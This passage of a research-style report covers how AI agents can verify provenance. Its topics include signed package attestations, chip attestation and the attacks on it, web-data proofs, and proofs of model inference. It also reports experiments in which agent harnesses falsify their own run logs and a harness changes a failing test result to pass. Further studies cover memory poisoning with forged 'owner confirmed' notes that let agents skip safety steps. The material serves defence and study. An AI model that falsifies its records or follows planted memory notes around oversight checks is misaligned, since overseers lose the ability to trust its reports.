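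The attack on TanStack, a family of packages for building websites, was harder to catch. According to *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security firm CybelAngel, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on 11 May 2026. One of those packages gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week. All 84 versions had valid SLSA attestations. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case of malicious packages with valid SLSA attestations in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

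According to SLSA (2026), the standard's own project, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic process ran their code before anybody had accepted it. That code altered a store of files, which TanStack's release process loaded the next time it ran. The attackers' code then took the temporary credential that allowed the release process to publish, and the attackers published their packages directly. The attestations named the right repository and release process.

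In a narrow sense those attestations were accurate, because the packages did come from TanStack's release process. The attackers got inside the process whose output the signature certifies, without forging anything, much as Horshack had got a picture inside the camera. SLSA's stricter build level requires that one build be unable to contaminate files that another will use. An agent should therefore check both whether the attestation is valid and how well the build was protected.

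### A receipt for every statement

A supplier that keeps these signed statements private could show different ones to different customers or discard those that become embarrassing. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SCITT, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standards-track document in June 2026. SCITT extends the idea of public logs for website certificates to statements about any product, including in-toto and SLSA records.

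Suppose a laboratory has tested the scanner software that Warehouse 7 uses. Its statement passes through four steps:

1. The laboratory signs the statement "Version 3.2 passed our test", with its own name and the name of the product.
2. A log operator, which SCITT calls a transparency service, checks the signature and applies its registration policy. The policy must itself be in the log, so that auditors can repeat the checks.
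3. The operator adds the statement to its append-only log.
4. The operator returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

The laboratory can attach the receipt to the statement and send both to agent A, which can check them offline. A statement may also have receipts from several logs, so nobody has to rely on just one operator.

The operator does not have to read the statement, which may be encrypted. Birkholz and colleagues write that issuers can make false statements and that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". If a statement is mistaken, the laboratory can supersede it with a new one and other issuers can contradict it, but agent A has to look for these later entries, as in any append-only ledger.

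Issuers can also choose what to register. A laboratory that ran five tests on a piece of software could register only the one that the software passed. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept statements without receipts, which forces the laboratory to log any result it wants customers to rely on, but it can still leave out the four failures. To detect them, a reader would need another source, such as the software company's record of how many tests it paid for.

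The specification leaves open how to revoke stolen keys. If someone steals the log operator's own key, the operator may restore the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts. This is a sensible way to recover, but readers who saved a later root will find that the new log does not extend it. The operator will have to persuade them that it removed only the thief's entries.

### The case for signed provenance

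Defenders of these standards can fairly say that a signature is useful even though it was never meant to establish the truth. It identifies somebody responsible, narrows an investigation and gives the issuer a way to withdraw trust. Birkholz and colleagues expect reputable issuers to review their statements more carefully when anyone with access to the log can read the complete list.

The failures themselves partly support this. TanStack's attestations pointed investigators to one release process, so they did not have to begin with every programmer's computer. Nikon could identify the affected pictures by their certificates and disown them all at once. If the camera had written unsigned labels, Nikon could have warned the public, but no program could have acted on the warning.

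These benefits begin only after somebody notices a problem. Horshack announced what he had done, but a fraudster would have kept quiet. Provenance also can't show that the named signer was the wrongdoer. TanStack's identity was on 84 malicious packages that its programmers had not written. A system that automatically lowered the reputation of anyone whose identity was on a malicious package would have punished TanStack, the victim.

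### What an agent may infer

A valid credential lets an agent conclude that a particular key signed this exact file or statement, and that the certificate's issuer had vouched for the key. The harder it is for dishonest parties to get a valid credential, compared with honest ones, the more the credential should raise the agent's confidence in the content.

Suppose that 1% of a project's new package versions are malicious. The project attaches an attestation to 99% of its genuine versions, and attackers manage to get one for 10% of theirs. Suppose also that 20% of the pictures of warehouses on a social network are fake. Because the network strips manifests, only 2% of the genuine pictures and 0.5% of the fakes still have one. Bayes' rule gives these chances of fraud:

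| Item | Before looking for a credential | Valid credential | No credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package version | 1% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Picture on the network | 20% | 6% | 20.2% |

An agent should therefore refuse a package that has no attestation if the project normally provides one. This rule would have stopped the malicious Axios versions. For the picture, a missing credential is almost no evidence, and an agent that rejected every picture without one would discard 98% of the genuine ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a C2PA manifest evidence "when present and silent when absent", a description that fits pictures better than packages.

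The 0.1% figure holds only if attackers seldom obtain attestations. If all of them could obtain one, as TanStack's attackers did, a valid attestation would leave the risk at its original level of about 1%. An agent should also question labels that mark a picture as synthetic. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes attacks that make genuine pictures look synthetic, and a supplier could use one to discredit the inspector's photograph of the empty bay.

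When an issuer revokes a credential, it no longer vouches for it. An agent should then treat the item as unsigned, not as false, since most of the pictures whose credentials were revoked in the Nikon case may well have been genuine. If a thief stole the signing key on a known date, an agent can still rely on earlier signatures, provided a trustworthy record shows when the signer made them. The 1F916 Protocol Project records revocations in its witnessed log for this reason. It concedes that nobody can tell the thief's signatures from the owner's between the theft and the revocation. In Nikon's case, the fault had existed since the launch, so there was no safe earlier period.

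Agents also have to check explicitly whether a certificate has been revoked, and they must distinguish "not revoked" from "not checked". A program that treats the two alike will accept images signed with revoked certificates, such as the pug in the cockpit. Even a correct result holds only for the moment of the check. If agent A checks the inspector's photograph at nine and the camera's maker revokes the certificate at noon, agent A will learn of it only by checking again or subscribing to revocation notices.

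## Attestation: what hardware and cryptographic proofs certify

A valid signature on "Warehouse 7 holds 400 units" shows that the stock server's key signed the entry, but not how the server arrived at 400. A manager could have typed the number in, or changed the counting program overnight. Three techniques give evidence about what happened before the signing:

| Technique | What a valid result proves | What it assumes | Running time, compared with no proof |
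|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The server started with this counting program | An honest and competent chip maker, and hardware that nobody has tampered with | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Web-data proof | The delivery firm's website said "400 cartons delivered" | A truthful website and an honest notary | 2 to 5 times |
| Proof of computation | This model answered "400" when given this photograph | A model that can count, and a photograph of the right bay | 100 to 10,000 times |

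The running times are rough estimates for AI agents from Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*.

### A chip that vouches for a program

Suppose Warehouse 7 runs its stock system on a machine rented from a cloud company. The buyers want to know that the machine runs version 3.2 of a published counting program, and not a version that somebody has altered. Some AMD and Intel chips can isolate a program from everything else on the machine, in what engineers call a trusted execution environment, and sign a report on the code they loaded. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's version works. Applied to the warehouse, it has six steps:

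1. A security processor on the chip loads the program's initial memory one page at a time. After each page, it hashes the previous result together with the page's own hash, address, type and permissions. The final hash is the measurement, and it changes if anybody alters one byte or loads the pages in a different order.
2. Agent A sends the running program a random number. The program hashes this number together with its new ledger entry and passes the result to the security processor, which has room for 64 bytes of such data.
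3. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, those 64 bytes and the version of the chip's own software (its firmware). It derives the signing key from secrets that AMD fused into the chip and from the firmware version.
4. Agent A obtains the chip's certificate, follows AMD's signatures back to AMD's root key, and checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate. It should already hold a copy of the root key, or an attacker could supply a fake one.
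5. Agent A checks the signature on the report.
6. Agent A compares the measurement with the one it expects for version 3.2. It also checks the 64 bytes and rejects firmware with known faults.

Without the last step, agent A would know only that some program had started on a genuine AMD chip. Somebody has to compute the expected measurement from the published source code, which works only if everyone who builds the program gets identical files.

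An attestation measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct, so a program with a back door can be measured like any other. It also covers only startup, so it leaves out files that the program loads later, and a report from eight o'clock still passes every check if an attacker exploits a bug at nine. Attestation can show outsiders which AI agent harness started, so they needn't take the owner's word for what software writes the log. But the measurement stays the same if the agent later reads a malicious instruction on a web page.

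The buyers have to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys, as well as whoever has physical possession of the machine. Asad and colleagues point out that this is usually a cloud company, which also runs the software around the program. AMD's design treats that software as hostile but assumes that the company won't physically attack the chip.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestations. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that puts NVIDIA's signed report about a GPU into the free field of Intel's report about the main processor, so that one signature covers both. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of generative models, also combines Intel and NVIDIA chips, and assumes that both work as their makers describe.

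### Laboratory attacks on chip attestation

Researchers published three physical attacks in autumn 2025 and two attacks through software in 2026:

| Attack | Products affected | Access and budget | What attackers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $50 | Read protected data and tamper with them |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, about $1,000 | Pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware |
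| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 | Sign any Intel report, reuse another computer's NVIDIA report, and extract keys from protected programs on AMD chips |
| BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP, first generation (EPYC Milan) | Control of the host's software, no physical access | Forge reports for any firmware version |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP, on EPYC processors | Control of the host's software, no physical access | Read and change protected memory, and forge reports |

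The low cost of the attack equipment was the main surprise. The Battering RAM device, which KU Leuven researchers developed with British colleagues, costs less than 50 euros, according to the university. WireTap obtained a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes (SecurityWeek), using a set-up that cost about $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of $170,000 for this kind of equipment, but describes a set-up built from second-hand parts that extracted an attestation key from a machine Intel's own check rated as fully up to date.

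With that key, Chuang and colleagues could run an unprotected language-model service that still passed NVIDIA's attestation, by presenting a report from another computer's GPU. Putting the GPU's report inside Intel's report therefore helps only while Intel's key is safe. They also showed that an operator of BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could trade ahead of its users without detection.

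The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such attacks are out of scope, and Intel indicated to the TEE.fail team that no software update could change how its current chips encrypt memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and its reply to Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, both say that AMD plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's stated guarantee for its H100 processor also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

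This is a reasonable position for a guarded data centre, but some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. At Warehouse 7, if the stock server is in the back office, the warehouse, which has a motive to lie, also has physical access to the machine. For about $1,000, it could sign reports for a counting program that it never ran. If the server is in a large company's data centre, the warehouse would need an accomplice there. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks have begun to verify where machines are, or to accept only particular processors in places known to be secure.

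Checking the location doesn't help against the two software attacks. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from its firmware version, so that a chip with old, faulty firmware can't sign reports as an updated one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the secret from which a first-generation chip derives all these keys, so they could forge a report for any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Disclosure doesn't help a buyer who relies on the report to learn whether the warehouse has installed the fix. Agent A would do better to refuse reports from first-generation chips.

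Tom's Hardware reports that the Fabricked attack succeeded in every attempt. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a fault of this type in some newer processors and lists AMD's released and planned fixes.

### Proving what a website said

Suppose agent A logs in to the delivery firm's website and reads that the firm has delivered 400 cartons to Warehouse 7. Agent A wants to prove this to B and C, who have no account there. A saved copy of the page wouldn't prove it because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, doesn't sign the data it carries. The website and agent A share a secret session key, and anyone with that key, including agent A, could have produced the message. Websites could switch to a version of TLS that signs everything, but each site would have to upgrade.

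Town Crier places an attested program between the agent and the website. The program fetches the page and signs what it receives. This is fast, but the program handles passwords and the website's replies unencrypted, so the chip has to keep them secret as well as run the right code.

DECO instead splits the session key between the agent and a second party, here called a notary:

1. Agent A and the notary set up the connection to the delivery firm's website together, so that neither has the whole session key.
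2. They jointly encrypt A's request, without the notary being able to read it.
3. When the encrypted reply arrives, A commits to it before receiving the rest of the key. After that, A can't substitute a reply of its own.
4. A reveals the number of cartons to B and C, but not its password, and proves that this number was in the reply.

TLSNotary, from the Ethereum Foundation, works in much the same way. Its notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange. DECO can also prove a statement about hidden data. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a user who proves that an account balance is above a threshold without revealing the balance. Companies now sell many such services as "zkTLS", including some that rely on chips and use no zero-knowledge proofs.

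Grigor and colleagues measured the delay when an agent calls a language model over the web. A short exchange with GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds directly, 2.3 seconds through a program like Town Crier and 3.3 seconds with a TLSNotary notary. By the 32nd exchange, the notarised call took 7.3 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. These delays are acceptable for a purchasing agent that places a few orders a day.

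The guarantee fails if agent A and the notary collude, because together they have the whole key and can forge a reply. Sharing the notary's role among several independent parties makes collusion harder. The proof also doesn't show whether the website is right. If the delivery firm copies its figure from the warehouse's stock system, agent A has proved only that the firm's website showed the copied figure.

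Web-data proofs are most useful for records behind a login, which other agents can't look up. Agent A can still choose what to show, for example by querying the website on ten mornings and publishing only the most favourable reply. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't stop an agent from presenting an old reply as new. Entering the proof in a ledger doesn't prevent this, because an old reply can get a new time-stamp.

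### Proving a calculation

The simplest way to check a calculation is to repeat it. If two parties get different results, they can compare hashes of their intermediate steps and search for the first one that differs. A referee then reruns only that step. In a calculation of a million steps, the search takes about twenty comparisons. This method needs only one honest party, but all the machines have to produce identical results from identical inputs. That is harder to ensure with language models, since different GPUs may round numbers differently.

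A mathematical proof spares the reader from repeating the work and can hide the inputs. In Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the main ingredients are a commitment to the data and a method called sumcheck, which proves that many numbers add up to a stated total. Suppose the warehouse has committed to counts of 100, 60, 150 and 90 for its four bays and wants to prove that they total 400. It labels the bays with pairs (*x*, *y*) of zeros and ones, and writes a formula that gives the right count for each bay:

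*f*(*x*, *y*) = 100(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 60(1 − *x*)*y* + 150*x*(1 − *y*) + 90*xy*.

1. The warehouse adds up the formula over *y* and sends agent A the result, *g*(*x*) = 160 + 80*x*. Agent A checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 400.
2. Agent A picks a random value for *x*, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 560. The warehouse sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(5, *y*) = 350 − 140*y*. Agent A checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 560.
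3. Agent A picks a random value for *y*, say 3, and computes *h*(3) = −70. The warehouse uses its commitment to prove that *f*(5, 3) is also −70.

To claim a total of 900, the warehouse would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 410 + 80*x*. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random *x*. The warehouse then has to send another false line in the second step, and the third check almost certainly fails. Real systems choose the random values from a very large range and mask the messages so that they reveal nothing about the counts. A sum of a million terms takes about twenty rounds.

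A neural network consists largely of such sums. For other operations, the party making the proof shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance. Agent A could thus learn that a particular model answered "400" when given the photograph with a certain hash, without learning the model's internal numbers (weights), but the model may still have miscounted.

### What proofs for large models cost

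Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers report. The hardware and settings differ, so the rows are not directly comparable:

| System | Model size (parameters) | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over a prompt of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | 270 million | A whole generated text | 86 tokens a minute |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One step of further training | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
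| Attestable | 31 billion | A model's output | 53 tokens a second |

Attestable's August 2026 figure would make proofs practical for many everyday uses. But noze reports that the company had not named its proof system as of 12 August, so outsiders could not judge how hard a proof would be to fake.

The other systems are slow partly because they have to account for every intermediate number, using arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for. Memory is often the first limit. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, the job didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried. Checking a proof can also be slow. For VeriLoRA, it took 14 to 31% as long as making the proof.

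The measured systems also convert the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values first. The proof then applies to the converted model, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

Checks that need less computation rest on less well-founded assumptions. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider puts the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree, and the client checks a few randomly chosen paths through the network. The method assumes that a different model would leave a noticeably different trace. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. This comparison probably overstates the speedup, since Xia and colleagues needed only 48 seconds to run zkLLM on a model of the same family and size, but the commitment is still thousands of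 times faster. The proof is larger, however, at more than 3 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a system that provisionally accepts an answer based on a chip's attestation, lets others challenge it, and requires full proofs at random in case somebody has compromised the chip. In simulations, the system reached 99% of the throughput of a centralised service. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that lets a client outsource inference on a 70-billion-parameter model and check the result with 179 megabytes of storage, where running the model locally would take 140 gigabytes.

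### Tying an entry to the process that produced it

Agents can combine these techniques. Suppose agent A's program calculates Warehouse 7's stock from the delivery firm's records and enters "400 units". *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a single proof that a named website sent the data and that a stated program produced the output from them. A public hash of the data prevents A from substituting other figures between receiving the data and running the program.

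Grigor and colleagues prove that a chain of such proofs is secure only against attackers whom every component can withstand. They built a trading agent that gets public prices through an attested program and uses a notary for its calls to a language model, because those calls contain secrets. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when an attested program also handled the model calls.

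How much an attestation helps a reader depends on where the interference would have occurred. Agent A's confidence in the entry was 87% when there was a 10% chance that an adversary controlled the stock system. Suppose this 10% is made up of a 6% chance that someone altered the counting program and a 4% chance that someone fed false labels to the scanner. A sound attestation rules out the altered program, so the chance of interference falls to 4/94, or about 4.3%, and A's confidence rises to 91%. If the warehouse can forge attestations, A's confidence stays at 87%.

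A ledger also makes attestations more useful. In the second step of the chip's procedure, the program can use the ledger's latest root in place of agent A's random number. Nobody could have known that root before the operator computed it, so the report must be newer than the root and older than the ledger entry that contains the report. Every later reader can therefore place the report between two times, whereas a random number from A would convince only A that the report is recent. The ledger can also list the measurement of each approved program, which stops the warehouse from giving different buyers different "official" versions.

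Attestations also make errors easier to trace. If someone discovers a bug in version 3.2, agents can find every entry whose report contains that version's measurement. If a chip's key leaks, they can find every entry from that chip, as long as its reports identify it.

Somebody still has to carry out the checks correctly. A faulty checking program can accept a forged report as fact, as happened with price reports at the lending service Bonzo Lend. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, has a planned validation registry for recording the results of such checks.

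## Experiments: whether a ledger exposes false agent records and memories

Attestation can show outsiders which harness started, but not whether it then falsified its log. Suppose Warehouse 7 demands payment for 150 units. Agent A's owner replies that A never ordered them and offers as proof the harness's record of the run, which contains no order. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what an outsider like the warehouse can find out.

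### Records with one writer

Dai and colleagues first had a language model audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The model had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. It found no framework that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log that the harness itself writes, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing similar. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework with an independently checkable record. People rechecked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

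A developer could easily add a hash chain to such a log. To see what that would achieve, the researchers added one to aider, a programming tool, and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the hash chain check. The hash chain was working correctly, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

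Harnesses also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nothing in these 33 records suggests that content is missing, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

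### What readers notice

To test whether a careful reader could still catch a false record, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Eight tasks reproduced failures from real products, and six came from a standard collection of software bugs. Each harness did each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

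After reading the records from the first set, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the software fault in 91% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81%. With only the final code, no model did so in more than 17% of runs, so the records clearly helped them identify the fault.

The readers were much worse at judging what their answers were based on. They had to quote every passage they relied on, and a program labelled each quotation as written by the agent, by the harness (when it filed a tool's output) or by somebody outside the harness. Dai and colleagues counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anyone but the agent. This is lenient, since a harness can misreport a tool's output. Even so, only 69% of Claude's quotations were corroborated, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's. The models' own estimates were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher, so Gemini's estimate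 was about 96%. Depending on the model, 4% to 15% of quotations appeared nowhere in the material.

The researchers then made a copy of each of 115 records and removed, changed or added one passage in it. They refined these alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one. Each reader saw one version at a time:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered | Chance that a flagged record is altered, if one in ten is |
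|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 29% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by raising so many false alarms that its warnings would be weak evidence of an alteration. The researchers' software caused some of these false alarms by leaving placeholders where it removed repeated text, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points.

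Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Invented sentences were easier to catch, and Claude flagged all 14 when asked directly. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

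### A second account of the same run

A harness can leave things out of its record, but it still has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues added separate loggers for both. A relay logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. Another process logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service time-stamps the ledger's latest row.

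A program then compares the two accounts in both directions:

1. It looks for anything in the ledger that is missing from the harness's record. If the ledger contains a reply in which agent A orders 150 units and the record doesn't, the harness has left something out.
2. It looks for anything in the record that is missing from the ledger. If the record contains the message "order cancelled" and no such message ever passed through the relay, the harness has invented or rewritten something.

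For each record format, the comparison needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the record into pieces, and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes. It doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what sounds plausible.

The two checks found every falsehood in the 28 aider records. A harder test used 115 altered records from the runs with DeepSeek, in five formats. The program checked each record without the original, as an auditor would, and caught 109. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain. It flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals with the kinds of exemption that the researchers had named beforehand, but only one with exemptions that they added after reading the records.

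The runs with GPT-5.5 were the decisive test, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It did report missing content in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. The same rules then caught 52 of 56 alterations in records from the other two harnesses and flagged none of the 56 clean ones as containing invented text. To check that the rules weren't too loose, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different run, and the program flagged them all.

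The program raised no false alarms on 140 clean records, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%. If one record in ten were altered, at least 83% of the program's flags would be correct, compared with 52% of those from Claude, the best of the readers.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add falsehoods that the program would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that reused genuine text from the record. A one-line repair stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

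Simply giving readers the ledger helped much less. In the first set of runs, their success at naming the fault changed by two points or less. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger shows only that the agent produced those words. The researchers did not ask readers who had the ledger to look for alterations, so a reader who knew how to use it might do better.

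### When the harness also misleads the model

Suppose a program in the harness changes a test result from fail to pass before it reaches the model or the record. The relay will log the false result, because that is what the model received. Dai and colleagues set up this case in 14 runs. The log of model traffic contained the false result, and a reader with the ledger believed it.

The environment log exposed the false result. The second writer had recorded the test program's exit code directly from the operating system. An exit code is a number a program returns when it ends to signal success or failure. The recorded code contradicted the false result in all 11 runs where that result hid a real failure, and the check flagged none of 14 honest runs.

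However, an exit code shows only whether a test failed, not what the test printed. The last output of a run never goes back to the model, so if a harness changes a detail in it, neither log contains the original text. The program missed two alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs, and one was of this kind. The comparison also ignores the prompts that a harness writes itself, since nobody else witnesses them.

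Dai and colleagues kept the harness from tampering with the ledger by giving the two writers separate database accounts and making the relay the harness's only route to the network. But the ledger's operator could still rewrite it, and only a copy held elsewhere would reveal the change. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved such a copy, the model provider's own record of all 708 calls, and every call matched the ledger byte for byte, though they checked only one provider.

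All of this evidence comes from short programming tasks with one operator. A ledger for an agent that trades for months would be large. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, and the minimum it needed was 1.08 times.

### How memories lose their sources

An agent's memory is also a record that its own software writes and later treats as fact. Most memory systems use a model to condense conversations into short statements instead of keeping them whole. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this can remove the mark showing that a statement came from an untrusted source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes this process turning a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated assertion. An agent then acted on the assertion and granted somebody access they shouldn't have had. The wording influenced agents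 more than the source did. A confident claim kept its full effect when the memory introduced it with "a user states", but had no effect with "a user thinks". Similarly, a driver's remark that Warehouse 7 "probably has about 400" could become "Warehouse 7 holds 400 units" in agent A's memory.

Models are also poor at identifying afterwards where something came from, a weakness that *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) lists among the causes of attacks on memory. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a method borrowed from psychology. Six open models went through a list of word pairs in which the researchers supplied some of the second words and the model made up the rest. When asked immediately who had supplied a word, the models always recognised their own. When asked after the whole list, they correctly identified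 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones (guessing would give 50%). Without feedback the figures were 38% and 76%, so the models tended to attribute their own words to someone else. All six are older models, and word pairs are an artificial task, so today's best models may well do better.

An agent can no longer check a remembered claim once its source is lost. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested eight models with memories that had kept a conclusion but lost the material behind it. Such a memory was never better than an empty one, and four of the models confidently gave a wrong value instead of declining to answer. On a benchmark for agents that use tools, models with these memories recovered the right action at most 14% of the time, compared with 60% to 100% when the memory prioritized keeping the source material. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent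 solved in all three runs without memory but then failed with it. A model acting as judge attributed 52% of these failures to a memory that the agent had followed. As a remedy, the paper proposes linking each memory to the run it came from.

Tools for detecting the loss are recent. *FACTWASH* (2026) compares a stored memory with its source and flags a missing attribution or an increase in certainty. If it can't match the two, it marks the memory as uncheckable, which never counts as a pass. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) has a model identify the message that established each memory, and tells the model that the task is "source attribution, not truth verification". Either tool could show that the 400 units came from a driver's guess, but not whether the guess was right. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* compares two memory benchmarks and reports that neither tests whether a memory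 can be traced to its source.

### Checking that a safety step ran

Three systems let trusted software, rather than the agent, decide what a memory may justify. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) checks claims that a safety step has already happened. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which memories each new memory came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) ties each memory's authority to the channel it arrived through.

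| System | What it records | What it refuses | Time per check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | Each safety step that ran | Skipping a step that has no entry | 1.5 ms with 1,000 entries | The software that carries out actions, and its key |
| MemLineage | The signature and ancestry of each memory | Sensitive actions that rest on untrusted ancestors | 0.7 ms for eight memories | The host computer, the keys, and estimates of what influenced what |
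| Origin-bound authority | The channel each memory came from | Consequential actions that rest on untrusted channels, unless enough trusted parties confirm | About 0.001 ms | The channel labels, and the independence of those who confirm |

A call to a language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so none of these delays would be noticeable.

Suppose agent A must confirm each purchase with its owner unless it has already done so. Somebody who can write to A's memory could plant a note that the owner has confirmed. Rahman and Kim deal with this in three steps:

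1. When a safety step runs, the software that carries out the agent's actions adds an entry to a separate ledger. The entry contains the action *a*, its subject *x* (here, the purchase), the step number *s*, and a code computed as *m*ᵢ = HMACₖ(*a*ᵢ || *x*ᵢ || *s*ᵢ || *m*ᵢ₋₁). HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key *k*, so nobody without the key can compute a valid code.
2. When the agent decides to skip a safety step, a checking program verifies the chain and looks for an entry with the same action and the same subject.
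3. If there is one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise the program runs the step, whatever the agent's memory contains.

Rahman and Kim tested this with agents that had to validate a source before inserting a medical record, verify a claim before answering a question, or get a user's confirmation before a purchase. For each model they ran 180 trials with obviously forged notes and 300 with notes reworded to sound ordinary. No attack succeeded in any of these 1,440 trials. A second round compared several defences against the reworded notes:

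| Defence | Attacks that succeeded: GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Signature on every memory | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always perform the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signatures achieved nothing because the attacker controlled a component that had permission to write memories, so the forged notes carried valid signatures.

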